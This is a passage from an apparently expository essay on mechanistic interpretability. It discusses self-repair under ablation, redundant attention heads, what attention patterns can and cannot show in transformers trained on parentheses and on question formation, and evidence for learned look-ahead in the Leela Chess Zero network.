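| Both digits, such as 13 + 35 = 50 | 16 | 0 |
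| Last digit only, such as 25 + 16 = 43 | 14 | 0 |

Removing the heads helps on the first kind of sum and hurts on the other two. The model seems to apply a rough correction without reliably detecting which sums need it. A test with enough sums of the second and third kinds would show that the heads are necessary for base-8 addition, even though the model can hardly add in base 8.

### How later components compensate

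Removing heads had a large effect in these examples, but self-repair can make the effect small even when a component contributes a lot. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing facts such as which sport an athlete plays. It compared how much each layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated.

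Ablating a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because the ablation may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, later layers compensated for the ablation of attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 contributed more to the same answer, and some later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less.

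The model compensated in this way even though its developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on general text:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network makes up for 60% of the loss. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

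Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model overcompensated and predicted the right token more strongly than before the head was ablated. So no fixed correction can turn an ablation score into a measure of what the head contributed.

Possibly 30% of the repair comes from LayerNorm alone. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If the head acts only on the final logits, then

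change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Scaling the stream up by 2% makes up for more than half of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Margins are less sensitive to this scaling because they are usually smaller than the logits, so a margin of 3.5 would gain 0.07.

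The results also depend on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. S fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

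### Backup heads and missing suppression

The indirect-object circuit shows two other kinds of repair. When the name movers are missing, backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it more strongly. The negative heads, including L10H7, attend less to the name because the model predicts it less strongly, so they suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10.

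Backup heads replace the lost copying, while negative heads only stop opposing the answer. If, for example, name movers add 3 to the margin and suppression takes away 1, removing the name movers also ends the suppression, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. An ablation score can't distinguish this from a backup head that adds 1.

In an informal 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small open model, one component seemed to matter only when the input was corrupted. The first prompt listed four fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango", and then named all of them again except Mango, the right answer. A second prompt named Mango instead of Orange, which made Orange the right answer.

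| Intervention | Mango's margin over Orange |
|---|---|
| None, first prompt | 9.35 |
| Remove layer 12 attention, first prompt | About 8.7 |
| None, second prompt | −10.72 |
| Remove layer 12 attention, second prompt | 0.08 |
| Copy layer 12 attention from the first prompt into the second | About 5.3 |

The experimenter concluded that the layer's attention heads were redundant under normal conditions and necessary under corruption. But the second prompt is a valid puzzle with a different answer, not a corrupted version of the first. A shortcut could explain the difference between the two results. In both prompts, "Mango" follows "Grape and" in the original list, so a head that copies whatever followed "Grape and" earlier would answer "Mango" both times, which is right in the first prompt and wrong in the second.

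On this explanation, the layer helps identify the missing fruit in each prompt, but in the first prompt the shortcut hides the effect of removing the layer. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it used only one pair of prompts and one ablation method, zero ablation. Still, the patching result shows that the layer carries information that can change the answer, which ablation on the first prompt would have missed.

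### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Each stone then looks irrelevant if we ask only whether the window would have broken without it.

Ablating one component at a time tests whether the model needs that component while the others are intact. It therefore misses both components in a circuit like Heimersheim and Nanda's, where either A or B is enough to produce the behavior. A and B might both be active all the time, or B might be a backup that becomes active only when A is missing.

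| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A and hold B at its usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always active | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| B is a backup | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Removing both components shows that they are redundant but not which arrangement the network uses. The last test distinguishes the arrangements because holding B at its usual output prevents it from responding as a backup. Researchers can do this by recording the outputs of later components in the intact model and keeping them fixed during the ablation. In the second case, this would show that A normally supplies the answer, while in the first case, A's contribution becomes visible only if B is removed too.

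Testing combinations of heads soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Methods that search for a small sufficient circuit avoid testing them all, but may find only one of several such circuits. If two sets of heads can each do a task, different fits may keep different sets, which could explain why heads changed roles between Nam and colleagues' fits.

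Modulators can be redundant in the same way. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 often takes over when L10H7 is removed. Normally, once L10H7 has suppressed a word, the model no longer predicts it strongly, so L11H10 has less to suppress. If removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one, this would show that they back each other up, but they would still be suppressing copied words rather than working out the right one.

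## What attention patterns add to ablation

Ablating heads singly or in pairs shows how much a model depends on them, but not what they respond to. To study that, researchers often use attention patterns, which they can record without changing the model. A study of small transformers that classify strings of parentheses found that, in some cases, attention patterns and ablations supported opposite conclusions. A head that attends to the word a supposed algorithm needs therefore doesn't necessarily carry out part of that algorithm.

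### Two rules for parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. In the formulas, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols, and n is the length of the string.

- Counting rule: o(n) = c(n)
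- Nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

Both rules require equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Familiar data |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | Familiar data |
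| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Conflict test |

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get perfect accuracy with either one. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 conflict strings, which had equal counts but were not properly nested. These strings are "true" under the counting rule and "false" under the nesting rule, so the share of "false" answers shows which rule a model follows.

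The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer. They also differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the conflict strings, 66 models answered "true" every time, and 61 of them had only one layer. Another 28 models, all with two or three layers, answered "false" at least 90% of the time, but only three did so every time. The nesting rule therefore describes a tendency rather than an exact procedure for most of the models that lean towards it.

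### Heads that track violations

A violation is a position where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. The models give their answer at a token that marks the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from there. They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights separated violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Nearly all such heads were of two types:

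- A violation-detecting head attends more to violations.
- A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and more to the other positions if it is not.

| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | Positions 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| `())(((` | Position 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 |
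| `())(` | Position 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 4 |

The last row is a conflict string. Conflict strings always end with equal counts, so their last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to every symbol in these strings except those that break the nesting rule.

Whether a model had a hierarchical head on familiar strings was a good predictor of the rule it would use on conflict strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head answered "false" to most conflict strings. But the head was not essential, since 32% of the models that answered this way had none.

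Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a model learns, so Li and colleagues tested whether the heads help predict the rule beyond what these settings predict. They measured how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 50% is chance. On models held out at random, the settings alone scored 95% and the presence of a hierarchical head scored 85%. On models whose combination of depth and weight decay was missing from the fitting data, the settings scored 54% but the head still scored 73%, so the heads provide information about a model that its settings do not.

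### Ablations that reverse the expected result

To test whether the heads cause the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes the attention patterns and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the share of conflict strings labelled "false" by models with violation-detecting heads but increased it for models with sign-matching heads, which therefore followed the nesting rule more closely without these patterns. Changing one head at a time or replacing each pattern with its average had weaker effects in the same directions.

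Sign-matching heads are therefore more common in models that follow the nesting rule, even though these heads work against it. Li and colleagues suggest that they are either a side effect of learning the rule or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A malfunction could happen on `())(`, where equal attention gives the violation a quarter of the weight and a sign-matching head gives it less. The model would then get less information from that position, which it may need to reject the string. The experiments did not test this explanation.

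The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. It appears for heads identified on conflict strings, whereas the prediction used heads identified on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on conflict strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. Sign-matching on conflict strings also correlates with the nesting rule, so there is a mismatch between correlation and cause, but it does not apply to every head that helped with the prediction.

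The conflict test is also one-sided, because the nesting rule's answer is always "false". An ablation that made a model more likely to answer "false" on any string would look like an improvement in nesting. Any such general shift can't have been large, because half of the familiar strings should get the answer "true" and accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. A small shift could still affect the conflict results if the models gave "true" and "false" closer probabilities on conflict strings than on familiar ones.

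The effects of ablation on familiar strings and on conflict strings had a correlation of only 0.24. The effects on familiar strings were so small that there was little variation to compare, but a researcher still could not have used the effects on one kind of string to predict those on the other. Li and colleagues propose that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

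A simpler possibility is that familiar strings require only counting, which a head with equal attention can do. If it writes +1 for each opening parenthesis and −1 for each closing one, its average output is (o(n) − c(n))/n, which is zero only if the counts are equal. A model could then lose everything it uses to detect violations and still label familiar strings correctly.

Equal attention can even be enough for nesting. Li and colleagues cite a proof of this kind from *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen and colleagues, 2023). In one two-layer method, a head in the first layer computes the average (o(j) − c(j))/j at every position, and an MLP flags the positions where it is negative. A head in the second layer then averages the flags, and any result above zero means that the string contains a violation. Neither head attends more to violations than to other positions,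 so a search for hierarchical heads would find none. This may be why some of the nesting models had no such head.

### The first-symbol shortcut

On the conflict strings, eighteen of the one-layer models output "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" if it began with a closing one, rather than following either rule. Their outputs matched the nesting rule on about 55% of these strings, because that share begins with a closing parenthesis.

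On familiar strings, this shortcut would be right for every properly nested string but only half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. The models scored at least 99%, so they can't have been using the shortcut alone.

Li and colleagues hypothesise that the shortcut is a leftover circuit, which the models learned early in training and later suppressed on familiar strings but not unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this. All 18 models were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights, and all 60 trained with it followed the counting rule. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have used the shortcut earlier in training. However, the researchers could check individual answers only at five saved points in training, and they did not locate the circuit or whatever suppresses it.

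The same behaviour is possible without any suppression. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever this invented score is positive:

score = f − |o(n) − c(n)|

Here f is 1 if the first symbol is an opening parenthesis and −1 if it is a closing one. Every string in the study has an even length, so unequal counts differ by at least 2, which makes the score negative whatever the first symbol is. If the counts are equal, the score is f. Properly nested strings begin with an opening parenthesis, so the model labels every familiar string correctly. Conflict strings always have equal counts, so the first symbol determines every answer on them.

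Weight decay could remove f from this model too, because a constant would work just as well on the training data. The effect of weight decay therefore fits both explanations. A researcher could distinguish them by measuring how much the shortcut contributes on each kind of string. If the model suppresses the shortcut, its contribution should be smaller on familiar strings, whereas f is the same size on both kinds.

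An ablation can also miss a shortcut. In the invented model, f averages 0.5 over the familiar strings. Replacing f with that average leaves every familiar answer the same, which makes f look useless, even though the same replacement changes the answer to "true" on every conflict string that begins with a closing parenthesis.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are always the same word in the training sentences.

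The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers reliably attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these models preferred the main auxiliary on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did so. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head used the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one.

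The researchers then ablated these heads in all 59 models. Accuracy on new sentences changed by an average of +0.2 percentage points with average attention patterns and −0.7 points with equal attention. Neither change was statistically significant, and all the models remained perfect on familiar sentences. So here the pattern predicted the rule, but removing the pattern had no detectable effect.

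The name "main auxiliary-detecting heads" suggests more than the evidence supports. In a familiar sentence the first auxiliary is also the main one, so a head that always attends to the first auxiliary would also fit the name. The attention pattern can't show by itself whether a head is tracking the first auxiliary or the main one. Its link with the main-clause rule is a statistical finding about this group of models.

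Li and colleagues defend predictions of this kind by comparing them with genetics, where red hair is a useful marker of how people respond to painkillers even though it does not cause the response. But showing that the markers in their study work required a large group of models whose behaviour on new data was already known. A researcher with a single language model usually has no such group to compare it with.

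### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated what attention patterns show in recurrent networks, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and builds a representation at each word. Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied these networks in *Attention is not Explanation*. An attention layer combined the representations, and the network classified the text from the result.

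If attention identifies the words responsible for an answer, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with how much the output changed when they left out each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings. They also looked for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. One network classified a review as negative with a high attention weight on "waste", but it gave the same output when they moved the weight to other words, including "was".

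Jain and Wallace suggest this happens because each word's representation already contains information about the surrounding words. A network that attends to "was" may still be using "waste". In simpler networks that process each word separately, attention agreed much better with the other measures. The problem also applies to transformers, because earlier layers move information between positions before a later head reads them.

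Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that nobody had shown a trained network that would produce the alternative weights. The search had replaced the weights separately for each text and ignored the part of the network that computes them. They also argued that attention can explain an answer without being the only possible explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal, and on several tasks these did almost as well as networks with learned attention. On one news task, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the attention weights on such a task should make little difference, so the task is a poor test of whether attention can explain a network's predictions.

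They then gave attention weights from the recurrent networks to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model too. Another set of weights came from an "adversary", a network trained to give the same answers as the original while attending as differently as possible. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

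| Source of the attention weights | Film reviews | Diabetes diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights worked best on both tasks, which is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse, but they matched the originals on a fourth task, identifying types of anaemia. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the network, and that one answer might have several valid explanations.

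The two papers disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the results. Neither set of experiments shows that attending to a word makes a component compute the answer. A head's attention weights could show which words matter even if the head's effect on the answer is small, redundant or harmful.

### Choosing heads by their pattern

If a head's attention pattern revealed its function, researchers could find a known circuit in a new model by looking for heads with the right patterns. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. For each task, Xu selected the five heads that best matched a pattern and mean-ablated them together. As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

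The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points for the selected heads, followed by the average change for the random sets.

| Task and attention pattern | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: attends to the right name | +7 / +2.7 | −17 / −9.6 | −18 / −0.5 |
| Indirect object: attends to the repeated name | −33 / −4.4 | −32 / −6.6 | +1 / −10.6 |
| Complete a later year: attends to the decade of the first year | −69 / 0.0 | −1 / 0.0 | −5 / 0.0 |
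| Next item in a sequence: attends to the current item | −38 / −21.0 | −81 / −57.5 | −2 / −21.3 |

Some patterns did pick out important heads. Removing the selected heads in Pythia nearly destroyed its ability to complete a date range with a later year, while removing random heads had no effect. But removing heads with the same pattern had much less effect in the other two models, and removing heads that attend to the right name hurt performance in OLMoE but not in Pythia. The large drops in performance on sequences are less informative because many of the selected heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads can do severe damage.

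Some effects also did not show up in accuracy. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left OLMoE's accuracy about the same but reduced its margin from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, removing both these heads and the heads that attend to the right name lowered accuracy by 53 points, much more than the results of removing each group separately would suggest, and reversed the average preference between the two names. The heads that attend to the right name appeared dispensable when the others were intact, as redundant components often do.

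In one case, removing the selected heads improved the model's accuracy. The prompt stated where two people lived, and Pythia had to name the city of one of them. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4% when Xu removed the five heads that best matched the expected pattern. Removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token, and Xu thinks that this main function interfered with the task. Another possible reason is that the heads attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, so they may have carried both names to the output.

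In Pythia, leaving out heads that attend mainly to the first token produced a set that did support the task, since removing those remaining heads lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it excluded heads that were helping. Xu acknowledges that Pythia's city task is the only clear example of selected heads that interfere.

The study is a single-author preprint that uses one trained version of each model. It also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of indirect-object sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it did in more than 99%. The sentences are worded differently, but a discrepancy this large may mean there was a problem with the GPT-2 setup. The discrepancy does not directly affect the comparisons with random heads in the three larger models.

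### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it writes. Two heads with the same pattern can have opposite effects, as with the name mover and negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues also found that a few heads in their larger models attended to the same tokens as induction heads but lowered those tokens' scores instead of raising them.

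"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identifies induction heads by both where they attend and which logits they raise on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random tokens are useful because a head can't do well on them by relying on which words usually go together.

Olsson and colleagues also separated two ways in which a head can affect the rest of the model. It can supply content that later layers use, or it can change where later heads attend. An ordinary ablation removes both effects. Their pattern-preserving ablation removes only the first:

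1. Run the model normally and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the recorded patterns.

Suppose two name movers could read either Mary or John, and their combined contribution to the margin is

margin = 3 × (attention to Mary − attention to John)

An S-inhibition head normally reduces the name mover heads' attention to John, so they give Mary a weight of 0.8 and John 0.1. Without the S-inhibition head, they give each name 0.45.

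| Intervention on the S-inhibition head | Attention to Mary and John | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Full ablation | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0 |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | 0.8 and 0.1 | 2.1 |

The difference between the two ablations shows that this head works entirely by directing the name movers' attention. A researcher who used only the pattern-preserving method would conclude that the head does nothing. The method would probably also underestimate the earlier heads that determine where induction heads attend.

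The equal-attention ablation that Li and colleagues used on parentheses changes where a head reads from but leaves intact the weights that determine what the head writes about each position. Comparing it with a full ablation can show whether the head's effect depends on its particular attention pattern or only on passing along some average of the earlier tokens.

A more demanding test replaces a head's real attention pattern with the one a researcher's description predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports doing this in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, in a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues. One head seemed to always attend to the previous token, and forcing it to do so recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating it. A simple description of an induction head's pattern recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered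 another 10%, so the first description was incomplete.

A recorded attention pattern can rule out some explanations without any ablation. If a head gives a position no weight, it can't be carrying information directly from that position. A large weight is weaker evidence, because the position may hold information from elsewhere, and the head may use it to raise an answer's score, lower it, or redirect another head. Patterns and ablations together don't show which of these the sign-matching heads do. Their patterns respond to violations, and ablating them shows that they work against the nesting rule, but neither result shows what they write.

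## When heuristics may be the capability: chess and arithmetic

According to Premise 4, a component contributes the computation of a capability, K. K was easy to define for strings of parentheses, because a string either satisfies the nesting rule or doesn't. In other cases, researchers may agree on which components a network needs and still disagree about what K is. A chess network might find a good move by looking ahead or by recognising a familiar pattern, and a language model might subtract correctly by combining many rough rules.

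### The Leela network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. Its policy output gives a probability for every legal move after a single forward pass. A slightly smaller Leela network that also plays without search is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

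*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the training games came from self-play in which tree search chose each move. The network therefore learned to imitate the results of a search that it does not run. This makes some internal look-ahead plausible, but a network could also imitate search by memorising which moves tend to work in which positions.

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 24 heads per layer, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves might also be stored at the squares those moves involve.

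In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. They use "look-ahead" to mean that Leela represents a specific future move, such as the rook's, and uses it to choose the current one. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play, and they did not test whether Leela does this.

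### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. Many are easy to solve from surface features, so they used a much weaker chess network as a filter. It has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less.
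- Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the continuation was fairly obvious.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

They also used the weak network to choose corrupted positions for activation patching. Each corrupted position differs from the original by one added, removed or relocated piece. The change had to make the original best move a bad choice in Leela's evaluation but hardly affect the weak network's evaluation of it. An extra pawn that attacks g6, for example, would change the weak network's evaluation too much.

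In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, an online post with the same title as the paper, Jenner says the filter made the results much cleaner. He describes the work on these puzzles as studying how Leela outperforms the smaller network. The filter therefore removes puzzles that both networks can solve with simple heuristics, but it can't remove those that Leela solves with more detailed heuristics the smaller network never learned.

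The filter also raises the share of sacrifices. The opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. Most of the effects Jenner and colleagues found were weaker in the other 17%, so their evidence is strongest for sacrifices.

### Three lines of evidence for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues measured most effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability Leela assigns to the right move. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability from 50% to 18%.

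| Intervention | Fall in the right move's log odds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move ends, in layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most influential of 61 other squares |
| Zero one attention weight in head L12H12 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Much smaller effect from zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together |
| Stop heads for the relevant piece from reading the square where the third move ends | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect from blocking heads for other pieces, or from blocking a random square |

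The first intervention copied one square's activation from the corrupted position into the original. The square with the altered piece mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move ends mattered most in late layers. Both results follow from the architecture. Surprisingly, the third move's square was important in the middle layers.

Head L12H12 seems to carry information from that square to the square where the first move ends. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight linking these two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. Jenner and colleagues compared setting only this weight to zero with setting all the others to zero. On puzzles where the first two moves end on different squares, zeroing the others had the larger effect, so the head may do something else in those puzzles.

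The third intervention involved heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might help determine what it attacks from there. They blocked this information but left the connection between the rook's starting square and h4 intact, so the network could still represent the move itself. For this test, they used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move.

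The remaining evidence comes from a probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's activations. Given the square where the first move ends, the probe predicted where the third would end. On puzzles held back from its training, it was right 92% of the time using Leela's activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe's accuracy therefore comes mostly from what Leela learned and not from the probe's own training.

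In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Jenner says the probe result would be hard to interpret alone because it is only correlational, though clearly about future moves. The interventions provide causal evidence, but it is less obviously about look-ahead. Some puzzles showed no effect. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes to the activations. The researchers also have not shown that replacing one future move with another makes Leela choose a different first move to prepare for it.

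The interventions show that these components carry information that determines the right move. The knight sacrifice works only if the rook can safely reach h4, and L12H12 appears to pass on information from that square. This makes the head an implementing component by the definitions used here, but it doesn't settle whether the capability it implements is look-ahead.

### Longer and alternative lines

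*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. A probe identified the seventh move's destination square with low accuracy, but still more often than a probe trained on a random network.

Cruz labelled puzzles by the squares where the moves end. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves end on the same square and the third ends elsewhere, while in a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, but no head had a strong effect on 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In longer puzzles without checkmate, L12H17 seemed to have a similar role.

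The same regularity appeared later in the sequence. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect if the third and fourth moves ended on the same square and the fifth elsewhere, but hardly any if the fourth and fifth shared a square. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela reuses a mechanism at different points in a line. Such reuse suggests something more general than a separate rule for each position, but the dependence on captures and checkmates suggests that the network has specialised in certain patterns.

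Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. A network that compares lines should do this, but so should one in which two learned patterns each add to the score of a different move, because weakening one pattern makes the other pattern's move more likely. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

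In the interview, Jenner describes a similar test on a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate. Interfering with one left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high. Interfering with both lowered the estimate by more than the sum of the separate effects, as happens when either of two causes is enough on its own. He and his colleagues did not turn this into a systematic experiment.

### The case for multi-move patterns

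A commenter on Jenner's post proposed that Leela recognises multi-move patterns instead of looking ahead. For the knight sacrifice, the network might learn this in stages:

1. A knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white piece controls g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file.
2. The move fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook needs to go.
3. It also fails if a black bishop on d2 can return to h6 and block the rook's check.

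A network that had learned these conditions would also need information about h4, so patching that square would damage its play, and a probe could identify h4 as important. The commenter thinks the experiments show that Leela has the necessary information, but not how Leela obtained it.

The two accounts predict different behavior in unfamiliar positions. If no training game contained a piece that could block this checkmate, a network relying on patterns would have learned nothing that led it to reject the sacrifice when a bishop on d2 can block. A network that looked ahead could find the block by calculating the line, even if it had learned about blocking only from other positions.

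Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network could learn the exception for these exact squares or, more generally, for any rook checkmate on the h-file, for all rook checkmates, or for any attack that a piece can block. He thinks Leela is somewhere in the middle of this range, and he considers the attention heads the best evidence that it uses the same mechanism in many positions.

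The commenter proposed a thought experiment that does not need a sharp boundary. Suppose a network learns to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, and its developers remove one tactical pattern from the checkmate training only. The network would still choose the right moves in that pattern. If it looked ahead, it could follow those moves and predict the checkmate, but a network that only recognised patterns could not. Jenner expected checkmate predictions to generalise to a narrow pattern either way if the two outputs shared most of the network, so he did not think success would show that the network looked ahead.

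### A test on composed puzzles

In September 2024, the commenter published an informal test using composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games. The test started with 193,704 problems from a German chess composition association's website. Removing problems with unusual rules and checking solutions with a conventional engine left 54,424, of which 1,895 had exactly one winning move. White could win all of them, and 1,274 were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

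The test used Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. The premise was that if Leela chooses the right first move because it has found the checkmate, it should also predict a win.

Leela found the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. In the checkmate problems, it estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40% when it found the move and about 30% when it didn't. The estimate did not fall as the checkmates got longer, and Leela solved the longer ones more often. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to nearly zero even when Leela chose the winning move.

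These results suggest that Leela often finds the right move without recognising that the move wins. The evidence from problem length is weaker because, as the commenter pointed out, short problems may have more surprising first moves. The commenter also acknowledged that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

Jenner answered that many of the problems are probably too hard for Leela to understand, so it gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural. That is why he and his colleagues had removed puzzles that the weak network could solve. The commenter had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say it selected problems on which such networks do badly. Testing the weak network on all 1,895 problems would at least show how many first moves are easy to guess.

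The original experiments also tested the win estimate on Jenner and colleagues' puzzles. Intervening on L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49 on average, and the other interventions affected the estimate in much the same way as they affected the choice of move. In that set, the information that helps Leela find the move also contributes to its win estimate. The composed problems could still be too unfamiliar for the same mechanism to work.

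By the end of the exchange, Jenner and the commenter agreed on much. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he did not accept that the composed problems rule out a substantial role for look-ahead. The commenter believed that a network that truly learned to search would at some point replace stored knowledge with a general algorithm, while Jenner saw no particular point where this should happen.

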